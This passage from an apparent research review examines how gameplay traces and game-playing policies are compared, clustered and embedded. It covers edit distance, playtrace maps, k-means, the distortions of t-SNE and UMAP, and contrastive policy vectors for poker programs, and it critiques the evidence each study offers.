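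The groups also depended on what the researchers recorded about each point. On a level with enemies and health packs, position and health together gave four groups, while health alone gave nine. Search programs generated all these paths, so the comparison shows which measures can separate known routes, but it doesn't show how human players differ.

### Which actions, and in what order?

*Toward Strategy Identification and Subtask Decomposition In Task Exploration* (Odem, 2025) uses counts and then edit distance to compare the commands that people typed in twelve tasks across two hacking competitions. For each task, Odem first groups people who used similar commands about equally often, and calls each group a "bag of tools" strategy. Within each group, Odem then uses edit distance to find people who used the commands in a similar order, which is called an "echo" strategy. The measure is Jaro-Winkler,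 which gives extra weight to the start of a sequence.

In one task, people had to break into a remote server and find a file. Grouping them by counts produced eight groups, three of which contained an echo strategy. All six people in one group used the password-cracking program hydra, but only two were close enough to form an echo strategy. Both had done little except run hydra repeatedly.

Across the twelve tasks, only about half of the count groups contained any shared order. Odem takes this to mean that many sets of tools have no standard order of use. That may be right, but the groups are very small. In the server task, three of the eight groups had only one member and so could not contain a shared order. The fairer figure for that task is three of the remaining five groups.

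Keeping the two questions apart is still useful. If Odem had used only edit distance, people with the same tools but different habits would have looked unrelated. Using only counts would have made the six hydra users seem to share one method.

### What should count as the same?

The analyst has to decide which differences in a trace don't matter. Odem removed the details of each command, so that running two different Python scripts counted as the same action, and merged "python3" with "python". Odem also deleted commands that open a text editor, reasoning that writing a file doesn't advance the task until someone runs it. This makes the traces easier to compare, but it may hide whether a person wrote a new script or ran an existing one.

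The unit of comparison also matters. In *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues recorded 38 people playing ten levels of a game and trained programs to pursue single goals, such as killing every monster or leaving quickly. They measured how often program and person chose the same action, then questioned whether single actions were the right level to compare. Two players can take different steps around a pillar while both heading for the exit.

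Symmetry raises a similar problem. In Go, a game and its mirror image are strategically equivalent, but a program that compares coordinates will place them far apart. Bai and colleagues ran their battles on maps and on mirrored versions with the two sides' starting positions swapped. Their distance measure uses raw coordinates, so it would treat an attack and its mirror image as different unless the analyst flipped one first. In chess, swapping the colours and reflecting the board from top to bottom gives an equivalent game, but reflecting it from left to right does not, because that puts the king and queen on each other's starting squares.

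A trace also records what the opponent did. The same player may look cautious against one rival and reckless against another. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, deal with this by comparing actions only in situations that both players reached. In its simplest form, their playstyle distance is

d(A, B) = average over shared states s of W(π_A(s), π_B(s)),

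where π_A(s) is how often player A chose each action in state s, and W measures how much one set of frequencies must shift to become the other. The version they prefer gives more weight to states that came up often.

The difficulty is finding states that both games share. Two screens from a racing game are almost never identical, so Lin and colleagues train a network to sort screens into about a million types. If the types are too fine, the players share none and the distance can't be calculated. Types that are too coarse hide the situations in which players acted. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024) point out in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* that treating every screen as the same state leaves only overall action counts. Their newer measure combines several levels of detail. It also includes states that only one player reached, since a player's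 style may consist of steering the game towards certain positions, as Kramnik did against Kasparov.

Luck can matter more than the player in a comparison of two games. Nguyen and colleagues used JSON-Bag to identify which of five programs had played a game. In a separate test, copies of a single program played every game, and the task was to identify with JSON-Bag which of four random seeds (numbers that fix the shuffles and dice rolls) had been used.

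| Share identified correctly | Which of five programs | Which of four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Wonders | 74% | 94% |
| Dominion | 94% | 35% |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 72% | 98% |
| Can't Stop | 49% | 92% |

In three of these four games, the traces revealed more about the luck than about the player. Someone who clustered the traces without knowing this might mistake the clusters for strategies, when each one only reflected a particular run of cards or dice. Duplicate bridge avoids this problem by dealing the same hands at every table.

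### Testing a measure

The Prom Week study shows how to test a measure against human judgement. This is the natural test if the measure is meant to agree with people, but human judges are slow and expensive, and their opinions are themselves partly tacit.

The alternative is to create known differences and test whether the measure detects them. Lin and colleagues did this in 2021 with a driving program set to five speeds and five levels of random error in its steering and acceleration, which made 25 "styles". Their measure matched new driving to the right style 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. It distinguished the five levels of error 81 per cent of the time, though few people would call random error a style. A measure can therefore detect a real difference without showing whether it comes from strategy, skill or noise.

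When the players are programs, researchers can also compare their policies directly. Nguyen and colleagues found that JSON-Bag distances rose with the differences between policies. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.97 across six games, although each was based on only ten pairs of programs. In Dots and Boxes, JSON-Bag could not separate two of the programs, but their policies were the closest of any pair and each won about half of their games against the other, so the two probably did play alike.

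Planted styles are harder to control in people. Lin and colleagues asked human drivers to keep to a style of their own, such as staying on the road or on the grass. The measure then identified which of six drivers had produced a new sample of driving more than 99 per cent of the time. But surface alone can't distinguish six people who choose between two surfaces, so the measure must also have relied on other habits. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the planted style contributed.

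## What do maps and clusters of play records reveal?

Once researchers can measure how different two games or positions are, they can compare thousands of them and look for groups. They plot the results on a map or use an algorithm to sort them into clusters, hoping to find strategies that nobody thought to ask players about. The maps often show clearly where players get stuck. Showing that a cluster is a strategy is harder, because clustering methods find groups in almost any data and researchers usually name the groups afterwards.

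### A map of a puzzle

*Gameplay Analysis through State Projection* (Andersen, Liu and colleagues, 2010) introduced Playtracer, a program that maps what a group of players did on one level of a game. Each circle on the map is a game state that at least one player reached, and the circle is larger if more players reached it. Each arrow is a move between states.

Playtracer positions the circles by classical multidimensional scaling. This method takes a table of distances between every pair of states and places points on the page so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. A perfect match is usually impossible. Suppose a puzzle has one piece that can go in any of four squares. Each of the four states is two actions (pick up, put down) from every other, but four points on a flat page can't all be the same distance from each other.

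The researchers tried Playtracer on Space Rescue, a game they had designed to teach fractions, in which players place pieces on a grid to split lasers and steer them into targets. Their distance measure gave equal weight to the number of actions separating two states and the number needed to reach a solution. Including the second number makes progress towards the goal visible, but it also means that wrong turns appear far from the goal partly because the researchers built that into the measure.

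On one level, 19 of 35 players passed through the same wrong state, with the laser aimed at the top of the target, although a tutorial message had explained that it must enter from the right. On a harder level, most of the players who reached one state gave up, although they had placed both bending pieces correctly and only had to add the splitter to win. A designer who knew only the pass rate would have had no reason to examine that state.

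Some clusters on the harder level looked like strategies. In one, players had satisfied the first target in a way that made the second impossible. In another, which the researchers described as "complete confusion", no piece affected a laser. The researchers inferred these plans from the board and did not ask the players. They evaluated the tool by using it on their own game, which shows that the map drew their attention to plausible problems, but not how often such interpretations are right.

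### Too many states

Playtracer's map becomes tangled when a game has many states. In Refraction, another laser game about fractions, moving one piece by one square creates a new state, so two players doing the same arithmetic may share almost no circles on the map. In a game with continuous movement, two players hardly ever reach exactly the same state.

In *Feature-Based Projections for Effective Playtrace Analysis*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2011) asked designers to choose the features that matter, and treated states with the same features as one state. They had considered merging similar states with a clustering algorithm, but a designer can't tell what players in a mixed cluster are doing. For Refraction they used only the strengths of the lasers at the ends of a player's arrangement, so every way of making six lasers of strength 1/6 counted as the same state.

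The simpler map helped explain an earlier experiment, in which adding optional coins made people play less. On the second-to-last level, most players with coins kept to a complicated solution that would collect them, while players without coins mostly worked on an easy one. Because the experiment compared two versions of the game, this is better evidence of a cause than a map of one group would be. On this level, 27.4 per cent of the 2,000 players with coins gave up, compared with 21.8 per cent of the 174 without, but the second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

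In another game, Hello Worlds, players finished one level in 36 per cent of all attempts, but in 55 per cent of attempts that reached a certain state. The researchers called this a moment of insight. However, anyone who gets further through a level is more likely to finish it, and better players are more likely to get that far, so the rate could rise without any insight.

### Labelling the play first

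Choosing features by hand keeps a map readable but limits it to what the designer already had in mind. *Modeling Individual and Team Behavior through Spatio-temporal Analysis* (Ahmad, Bryant and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses more human judgement, called Interactive Behavior Analytics. Researchers watch an abstract replay, select a stretch of it and label it, for example as "Farm" or "Team Fight". The program Glyph then draws each player's sequence of labels and uses dynamic time warping to place players with similar sequences close together. If the picture makes no sense, the researchers revise the labels.

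The researchers first tried this on BoomTown, a game in which teams dig for gold, using five high-scoring and five low-scoring teams. The two groups fell in different parts of the map. In the round they describe in detail, a high-scoring team set off explosives inside rock formations, while a low-scoring team set one off where there was no rock. The labelers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

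The separation is less informative than it looks. One of the labels was "Explosive - Miss", which is a mistake by definition, so a map built from such labels will tend to separate good teams from bad. The map may also partly separate practised players from beginners. The researchers chose their ten teams from the 100 best and the 100 worst. Of these, 52 of the best were replaying the game, compared with 7 of the worst, and the ten chosen teams had a similar imbalance.

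The researchers also labelled two professional matches of Dota 2, a game between teams of five, with a kappa of 0.72. Players in supporting roles had similar sequences on both teams. In a one-sided match, the winning team's leading players attacked, while most of the losing team's leading players roamed and gathered resources. How close two sequences were on the map therefore reflected the players' roles and the state of the match, as well as any choice of strategy.

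One losing player did not fit this pattern. He kept gathering gold while his teammates defended, and his sequence resembled those from a much closer match. The researchers recognised a well-known plan, in which a team stalls until one hero is strong enough to turn the game around. The map showed that the player was unusual, but the researchers needed knowledge of Dota 2 to suggest the plan. Labelling the two matches took about ten hours, so the method suits close study of a few games better than a search through thousands.

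INSPECT, a newer tool from some of the same researchers, works on logged events and helps the analyst read a tangled map. Teng and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Unlocking Player Strategy*, describe how an analyst can hide rare events, colour a map by the difference between two groups, or trace back from a victory to what usually came before it. The tool also lists common runs of two or three events. For a run A, B, C, it reports how often players who did A and then B went on to C.

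In the published demonstration of INSPECT, the researchers simulated all 20 players and chose which seven would be experts. The simulated experts skip side quests and launch a spaceship by a route that takes 11 rounds instead of 14. This shows that INSPECT can display a difference between groups, but it is not evidence about real experts.

Teng and Seif El-Nasr also report uses of the tool on real games. In Sky: Children of the Light, comparing players on different devices helped reveal an unreported technical fault. In Guild Wars 2, the tool revealed sequences of skills associated with higher damage. Twelve Dota 2 players and coaches used it to study how teams choose their heroes and found it more useful than the usual statistics websites. Their responses are evidence that people like the tool and can form ideas with it, but those ideas would still have to be tested to see whether they lead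 to better choices.

### How clustering works

A clustering algorithm draws the boundaries between groups itself. The most common one, k-means, works like this:

1. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres, usually at random.
2. The program assigns each item to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its items.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no item changes cluster.

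Different random starts can lead to different clusters, and the program returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. If six items lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line and k is 2, the program can split them into 1–3 and 4–6, although the gap between 3 and 4 is no wider than any other.

The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For one item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its cluster, and b its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

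s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the item sits well inside its cluster, 0 means it is on the border, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. For the item at 1, a is 1.5 and b is 4, so s is about 0.63. The average for all six evenly spaced items is 0.51, so data with no gaps can produce a middling silhouette score. Moving the second group to 11, 12 and 13 creates a real gap and raises the average to 0.87.

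### From raw records to clusters

Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025), in *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*, tried to find styles without choosing features by hand. MicroRTS is a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. Thirteen programs played one another on 12 maps, and the researchers processed the records in five steps:

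1. They recorded the contents of every square and the player's orders, and cut the record into stretches of 32 moments.
2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each stretch into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the stretch from them.
3. They reduced the 1,024 numbers to 64 by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest.
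4. They ran k-means with 10, 13 and 16 clusters, comparing only the same part of the game on the same map and side.
5. They drew the 64-number lists in two dimensions with t-SNE, in a tool that plays the video of a game when the user selects its point.

For comparison, they also clustered 18 hand-made features, mostly the frequencies of different actions. They measured how well the clusters matched the programs that had played the games. The table gives results for a map held out of training. Both measures are about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Adjusted mutual information is based on how much information a game's cluster gives about which program played it, and the adjusted Rand index is based on whether pairs of games by the same program ended up in the same cluster.

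| Measure and number of clusters | 18 hand-made features | Network, actions only | Network, actions and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, 10 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mutual information, 13 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information, 16 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rand index, 10 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Rand index, 13 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Rand index, 16 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

These networks usually did a little better than the hand-made features, though one given only the states did worse on this map. The number of clusters often mattered as much as the choice of features. The autoencoder's main advantage is that people don't have to design features for each game.

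Yu Xia and colleagues point out that a program's name doesn't identify its style, since two programs may play alike and one program may vary its play. The replays showed that the clusters also reflected much besides style. Some programs had crashed, and their games landed beside those of PassiveAI. Other games formed a group because an early attack had overwhelmed the player before it could do anything characteristic. Mayari, one of the strongest programs, sometimes appeared among programs that move at random because one of its workers had lost its path to the resources and was shuffling back and forth.

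Bai and colleagues build their clusters differently in SAT-RTS, which analyses 8,100 simulated StarCraft II battles. Each new state joins an existing cluster if it lies within a set distance of that cluster's centre, and otherwise starts a new one. In one scenario, raising this distance from 1.0 to 1.1 reduced the number of clusters from 19 to 16 and the silhouette score from 0.94 to 0.49.

They then use multidimensional scaling to arrange whole battles in a landscape, with height showing how well each one went. The program interpolates the slopes between the sampled battles, so a ridge joining two victories doesn't show that a mixture of their tactics would also win.

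Bai and colleagues wrote rules that assign 18 tactic labels to action patterns, such as "greedy" for always attacking the nearest or weakest target. They coloured the patterns by cluster and took the matching colours as evidence of "clear causal relationships" between tactics, actions and clusters, but the colours show only that some tactics are more common in some clusters. The researchers repeated the analysis with four clustering algorithms and several numbers of clusters, which makes it less likely that the associations came from one choice of method.

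Comparing two battles comes closer to showing a cause. Both passed through the same clustered state, but the losing side had wasted a chance to fire by giving a defensive order, while the winning side had concentrated its fire on one enemy. Replaying the lost battle in the simulator with only the defensive order changed would test whether that order caused the loss.

### Half a minute of Minecraft

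Minecraft doesn't set players a goal, so clusters of play can't be checked against a score. In *BehaviorFormer*, Schneider, Fahrner and colleagues (2026) recorded 26 people playing for six hours and split the logs into 11,234 segments of about 30 seconds. They trained a network simultaneously both to predict the next event in a segment and to sort the segments into compact, well-separated clusters.

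The clusters reached a silhouette score of 99.5 out of 100, but the network had been trained on a version of that measure. When the researchers gave it little weight in training, the score fell to 54. The clusters' stability is better evidence, since ten separate runs produced almost the same clusters, with an average Rand index of 98.2 out of 100. But the researchers had chosen the settings partly for their stability, and doubling the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, cut the agreement to 34.1.

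The researchers kept 23 clusters and named them afterwards from statistics such as the players' height above ground and their most common actions. One cluster, "Stationary", held 6,318 stretches, or 56 per cent of the total. In the largest group within it, players did nothing. They might have been planning, talking to a teammate or away from the keyboard, but the log doesn't record which. Mining, building, farming and logging together made up less than 10 per cent.

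Some of the cluster names have good support. The three mining clusters, for example, occurred far below the surface, although the network had no direct record of height. Some boundaries between clusters came from how the researchers recorded the data. Each type of block had its own code, so cutting down spruce and cutting down oak or birch became separate clusters. Every cluster included at least 10 of the 26 players, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that the clusters represent shared activities, not individual styles. Knowing that a player is tunnelling doesn't reveal a strategy unless we also know what the tunnel is for.

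### When names outrun the evidence

In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) clustered individual decisions from 20 Atari games, using recordings that included the players' gaze. They trained six networks to predict a player's next action. Some networks received the whole screen and others only the area around the player's gaze, and some also received gaze maps or earlier frames. The researchers represented each decision as six numbers, the probabilities that the networks had given to the action the player took.

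The researchers used k-means to sort these lists into five clusters, because larger numbers produced clusters with very similar patterns. They named one cluster "Focus decides" because the networks predicted its actions well even without the edges of the screen. Its silhouette score was 0.59. Two others, "Complex contextual decision" and "Intent-driven decision", scored only 0.10 and 0.08, so a typical decision in either was almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to its own.

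Krauss and Yairi call the names "subjective heuristic labels", especially tentative for these two, and say that the clusters may not be clear modes of behaviour. They measured the networks' predictions, which got worse without gaze information and better without the edges of the screen. A player's intentions are only one possible explanation for this, but a reader who sees "intent-driven" on a chart will probably think that somebody measured intent.

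The researchers named another cluster "Unpredictable/Noise" because the networks gave the players' actions a probability of only about 10 per cent. They suggest that the players may have been inattentive or jittery. But the players may also have been following a plan that the networks had failed to learn. In that case, the label "noise" would discourage people from looking at the moments most likely to contain a tacit strategy.

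### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

Most recent maps of play use t-SNE or UMAP. Both try to keep close neighbours together and largely give up on preserving longer distances.

In t-SNE, let xᵢ be the list of numbers for game i and yᵢ its position on the page. The program first turns distances into probabilities that game i would pick game j as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

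where the sum runs over every game k except i. The program adjusts the width σᵢ so that every game has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number that the analyst sets and calls the perplexity. It then averages p(j | i) and p(i | j) and divides by the number of games to get Pᵢⱼ. For the page, it defines a matching quantity Qᵢⱼ proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and moves the points to make

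Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

as small as it can. Placing true neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, while placing two unrelated games close together adds little.

**Cluster size** is an unreliable measure of how much a cluster's games differ, because σᵢ is small where games are crowded and large where they are sparse. A group of nearly identical openings can fill about as much of the page as a group of very different ones.

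**Gaps** are unreliable, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) explains why. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the picture doesn't change. Suppose games in the same group are 1 apart and games in different groups are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The groups almost disappear, and the silhouette score falls from about 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clusters.

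Small changes in the data can also have large effects. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by about 1 per cent or less, and got very different pictures. Real data with many dimensions often have nearly equal distances between points, so the same problem can affect them. Running PCA first, as in the MicroRTS study, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

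**Distances between groups** mean little because pairs of unrelated games have almost no influence on the sum. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that the distances and orientation in a UMAP plot are meaningless and that each run may look slightly different. Analysts often interpret the distances anyway, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025).

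A t-SNE map of play records could hide a player with a unique strategy by placing them among the other players. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier as extreme, because every point must have some neighbours. In a sample of 5,050 bank customers, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudsters in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes others apart. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, it also drew similar-looking groups for strong and weak clusters and was unstable when distances were nearly equal. *DRtool* (2025) warns that both methods can show clusters in data that have none. They can also miss real ones. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE will separate groups that are far enough apart, but *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander,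 2021) reports clustered datasets on which it failed even after tuning. In the MicroRTS picture, one program appeared to belong with the random players, although k-means separated them quite well using the 64 numbers.

Some critics want scientists to give up such pictures. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, 21 researchers who work on these methods defend them (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025). They accept that projections distort the data, but argue that projections are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which scientists should then test with other methods. A picture can reveal things nobody would have thought to look for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or a group of retracted papers. They add that clustering also depends on subjective choices and may distort the data even more, since it forces continuous variation into separate groups.

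The MicroRTS study supports this defence. A researcher who noticed a few games beside PassiveAI on the map and played the videos would have found the crashed programs, whatever the island's size or position. Problems arise when a published picture is the only evidence for a strategy.

### Checking a cluster

Researchers can test a cluster in several ways before they call it a strategy.

1. **Repeat the analysis.** Run it with new random seeds and several numbers of clusters, and measure with the Rand index how often the same games stay together. The runs should include any training of the network, as they did for BehaviorFormer. Agreement between runs shows that the result is repeatable, though a confound such as the map or the player's role can be just as repeatable.

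2. **Shuffle the data.** Exchange the values of each feature between games at random, so that each feature keeps its range but loses its connection to the others. Then run everything again. If the shuffled games produce equally good silhouette scores, the original score is no evidence of a pattern. If the scores fall, the features are related, but they may still vary smoothly instead of forming groups. Artificial data with the same correlations and no gaps make a stricter comparison. For sequences, shuffling the order of actions within each game shows whether order mattered.

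3. **Watch replays blind.** Show a viewer two replays from one cluster and one from another, without labels, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing gives one right answer in three. To test a name, have one person describe each cluster from half of its replays and another use only the descriptions to sort the rest. Including some randomly assembled groups shows how easily people find descriptions for groups that mean nothing.

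4. **Ask experts to sort.** Give several experts the same unlabelled replays and let them make as many piles as they like. Compare the piles with one another, then with the clusters, and ask what each pile has in common. Experts who disagree with one another can't settle whether the clusters are right.

If experts agree with one another but not with the clusters, the algorithm may have grouped games by something trivial, or it may have found a regularity that the experts follow without noticing. Watching replays can help rule out crashes, luck and differences in role as explanations for the clusters. If a pattern remains, a researcher can test it by using a player's cluster to predict how they will play in new games, against other opponents and on other maps.

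## How is a whole policy turned into a vector, and what does the vector predict?

A point on a map of play records usually stands for one game or part of one. A policy is harder to place because it covers every situation a player could face, including those that never came up. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of turning the policies of poker programs into vectors, or lists of numbers. In the paper's two main games, the best vectors correctly identified which of 500 programs had played in about half of the tests. They also partly predicted a program's winnings, but were almost no help in choosing a strategy to beat it.

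### Two players who bet equally often

Kuhn poker, the simplest game used, has three cards: king, queen and jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player either checks or bets another chip. If the first player checks, the second player can bet or can also check, which ends the hand. A player who faces a bet must call it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

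The game has only 12 decision points, six for each seat. Each offers two actions, so 12 probabilities describe a policy completely. In a single hand, a player makes at most two decisions, and an observer sees the actions chosen but not their probabilities.

Suppose an honest player in the first seat bets only with the king, while a bluffer bets only with the jack. If they check and the opponent bets, both call with a king and fold anything else. Their average winnings per hand, in chips, depend on the opponent:

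| Opponent | Honest player | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | +1/6 |
| Always calls and never bets | +1/3 | −1/3 |

These players bet equally often, but neither is better against everyone. A useful policy vector should keep them apart.

### Behavioural embedding maps

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to go from representing single games to representing whole policies. A function Φ, called a behavioural embedding map, turns each trajectory (a play trace, including any rewards) into a point, such as the final state, the list of actions or the total reward. A policy can produce many trajectories, so it is represented by the probability that a game played with it will map to each point.

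They compare two policies by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If Φ is 1 when the first player bets and 0 otherwise, the honest player has probability 1/3 at 1 and 2/3 at 0. Someone who bets with the king and the queen has probability 2/3 at 1 and 1/3 at 0, so the distance between them is 1/3. The bluffer has the same distribution as the honest player, so their distance is 0.

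Pacchiano and colleagues point out that different policies can share an embedding. This was not a problem for them, because they wanted to train programs by pushing policies apart or pulling them together in some chosen respect. In one demonstration, they used average sideways movement as the map to send two policies towards different goals. The map's omissions matter more when the aim is to describe a player. Adding the card to Φ would separate the honest player from the bluffer.

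### Five ways to make the vector

Wang and colleagues created most of their players by giving neural networks random weights. The software's default weights produced networks that played much alike, so they used larger weights. They also tested Leduc poker, a six-card game with one shared card, two rounds of betting and 936 situations.

**The full table** lists the probability of every action in every situation. It takes 24 numbers in Kuhn poker and 2,808 in Leduc.

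**Compressing the weights** means training an autoencoder to encode a network's weights as a short vector and reconstruct them from it. Each network has more than 130,000 weights, even in Kuhn poker, where 12 probabilities are enough to describe a policy. Many different sets of weights also produce the same behaviour. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) discusses this redundancy. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the network's decisions.

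**Reconstructing behaviour** uses the same kind of autoencoder, but the rebuilt network only has to give action probabilities similar to the original's, so its weights can be completely different.

**Contrastive training** starts from records of play and needs no access to the network that produced them. The researchers took two records from each of N programs, played against different opponents, and trained an encoder to turn each record into a vector z. The loss, which training makes as small as it can, is

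L = −(1/2N) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ].

Here i and j are the two records from one program, and k runs over every record except i. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature t controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

The loss is small when a record's vector is much closer to its partner's than to the others. For example, two programs give four records. With t = 0.5, if a record has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two, the fraction is 0.71 and its negative logarithm is 0.34. If the record is equally similar to all three, the fraction is 1/3 and its negative logarithm is 1.10. Because the partners faced different opponents, the encoder has to find something about the program that stays the same across opponents.

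**Grover's method** comes from Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*. An encoder turns each situation and action in a record into a vector, then averages these vectors. A second network receives the average and tries to predict what the same player did in a different record. Training also adds a penalty,

(1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻²,

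where r and p are vectors from the same player and n is from another. The penalty is 1/4 when n is as close to r as p is, and approaches 0 as n moves away. The method therefore rewards vectors both for predicting actions and for telling players apart.

### What the vectors predicted

Wang and colleagues gave each kind of vector to a linear predictor, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results. In the table, "error removed" is the reduction in squared error compared with always guessing the average payoff. Each cell gives the result for Kuhn poker first, then Leduc.

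| Vector | Error removed: payoff against a random opponent | Error removed: payoff between two policies | Program identified, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | 0% / 0% | −10.0% / −5.1% | not tested |
| Reconstructed behaviour | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.3% | not tested |
| Contrastive | 71.1% / 27.8% | 47.2% / 8.6% | 47.9% / 57.8% |
| Grover's method | 72.4% / 32.3% | 51.6% / 18.7% | 25.7% / 38.9% |
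| Full table | 71.9% / 22.0% | 78.0% / too large to run | not tested |

Predictions from compressed weights were no better than guessing the average. Predictions from reconstructed behaviour also failed, which is more surprising, but there are reasons not to reject the idea because of this.

 

In all three Kuhn runs, the model predicted payoffs against a random opponent with the same error, to four decimal places, as always guessing the average. For payoffs between two policies, its error was within about 1 per cent of the error from guessing the average. The vectors may therefore have collapsed to nearly the same value for every program. The researchers also trained the Leduc version on only 2 per cent of the data. The same idea worked in *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025), where Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues compressed the policies of simulated machines into a few numbers and could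 still find good policies among them. Fraschini and colleagues, an overlapping group, report that this earlier method failed on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

A vector that predicts payoffs better doesn't necessarily contain more information about the policy. In Leduc, the full table contains everything about a policy, yet it predicted payoffs less well than vectors of 128 numbers. This is probably because a linear predictor with 2,808 inputs and only a few hundred policies to learn from fits noise in the data.

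Contrastive training was much better at identifying which of the 500 programs produced a record, a task where guessing would succeed 0.2 per cent of the time. A single Kuhn hand can unfold in only 30 ways, too few to tell the programs apart, so each record must contain many hands or something besides the cards and actions. Grover's method was better at predicting payoffs. Wang and colleagues explain these results by saying that contrastive training rewards any difference that separates programs, whether or not it affects the result, while predicting actions preserves the probabilities that determine winnings.

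An embedding tends to keep what its training rewards, but this comparison can't isolate that effect because the two encoders also differed in design. Grover and colleagues had compared the two parts of their own loss using the same encoder for both. Among simulated wrestling robots, training only to predict actions grouped each robot's records slightly more tightly than training only to tell robots apart. The result was reversed in a cooperative signalling game. Researchers should therefore test what a vector contains instead of inferring it from the loss.

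### Recognising an opponent and beating one

If a linear predictor accurately predicts the payoff between two policies from their vectors, this mostly shows that the vectors capture which policies do well in general, not how strategies interact. The predictor receives the two vectors side by side and can only add a score for one player to a score for the other. It therefore has to predict the same difference in payoff between the honest player and the bluffer against every opponent, although the honest player does worse than the bluffer against random play and better against the constant caller.

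Wang and colleagues came closer to testing interaction by using the vectors to help choose a counter-strategy. For each of 50 new opponents, they picked one of 450 programs, based on the payoffs those programs had earned against opponents with similar vectors. They compared this method with always picking the program that did best on average, and with the best possible choice.

| Average payoff | Liar's Dice | Leduc poker |
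|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.538 | 1.899 |
| Chosen with contrastive vectors | 0.351 | 0.935 |
| Best program on average | 0.343 | 0.923 |

The vectors gained about 4 per cent of the available improvement in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and 1 per cent in Leduc, where the gain could easily be due to chance. Vectors from Grover's method gained essentially nothing. The researchers also trained a new measure of similarity to match payoffs, but it didn't help. They concluded that the vectors lack the necessary information.

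That conclusion may be too strong. Grover and colleagues trained new wrestling robots that received the opponent's vector while they fought. These robots did better against unfamiliar opponents than robots without the vectors. They did worse when given the wrong vector, so they were using the information in the vectors. Wang and colleagues didn't train poker players this way with either the contrastive vectors or Grover's.

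Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, add a training loss that places policies with similar payoffs close together. They argue that contrastive methods that only separate policies break the space into fragments. The added loss makes it easier to search for a policy with a desired payoff. It would be less suitable for studying style, since two players can get the same payoff in very different ways, although using several kinds of payoff at once would separate some of these players.

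### Small games and random players

Wang and colleagues report preliminary results for Liar's Dice, with about 1,000 situations, and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks, with about 500,000. The contrastive vectors identified 89.5 per cent of programs in Liar's Dice and 97.5 per cent in phantom tic-tac-toe, compared with 76.6 and 95.8 per cent for Grover's method. Grover's method was still better at predicting payoffs against a random opponent. In phantom tic-tac-toe, it removed 48.5 per cent of the error, compared with 9.0 per cent for contrastive training.

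Identification probably became easier because random networks can differ in many more ways in a larger game. These games are still tiny, but the full table was already too large to use for phantom tic-tac-toe, which is played on nine squares. Methods that learn from records are therefore the only practical choice for anything like chess.

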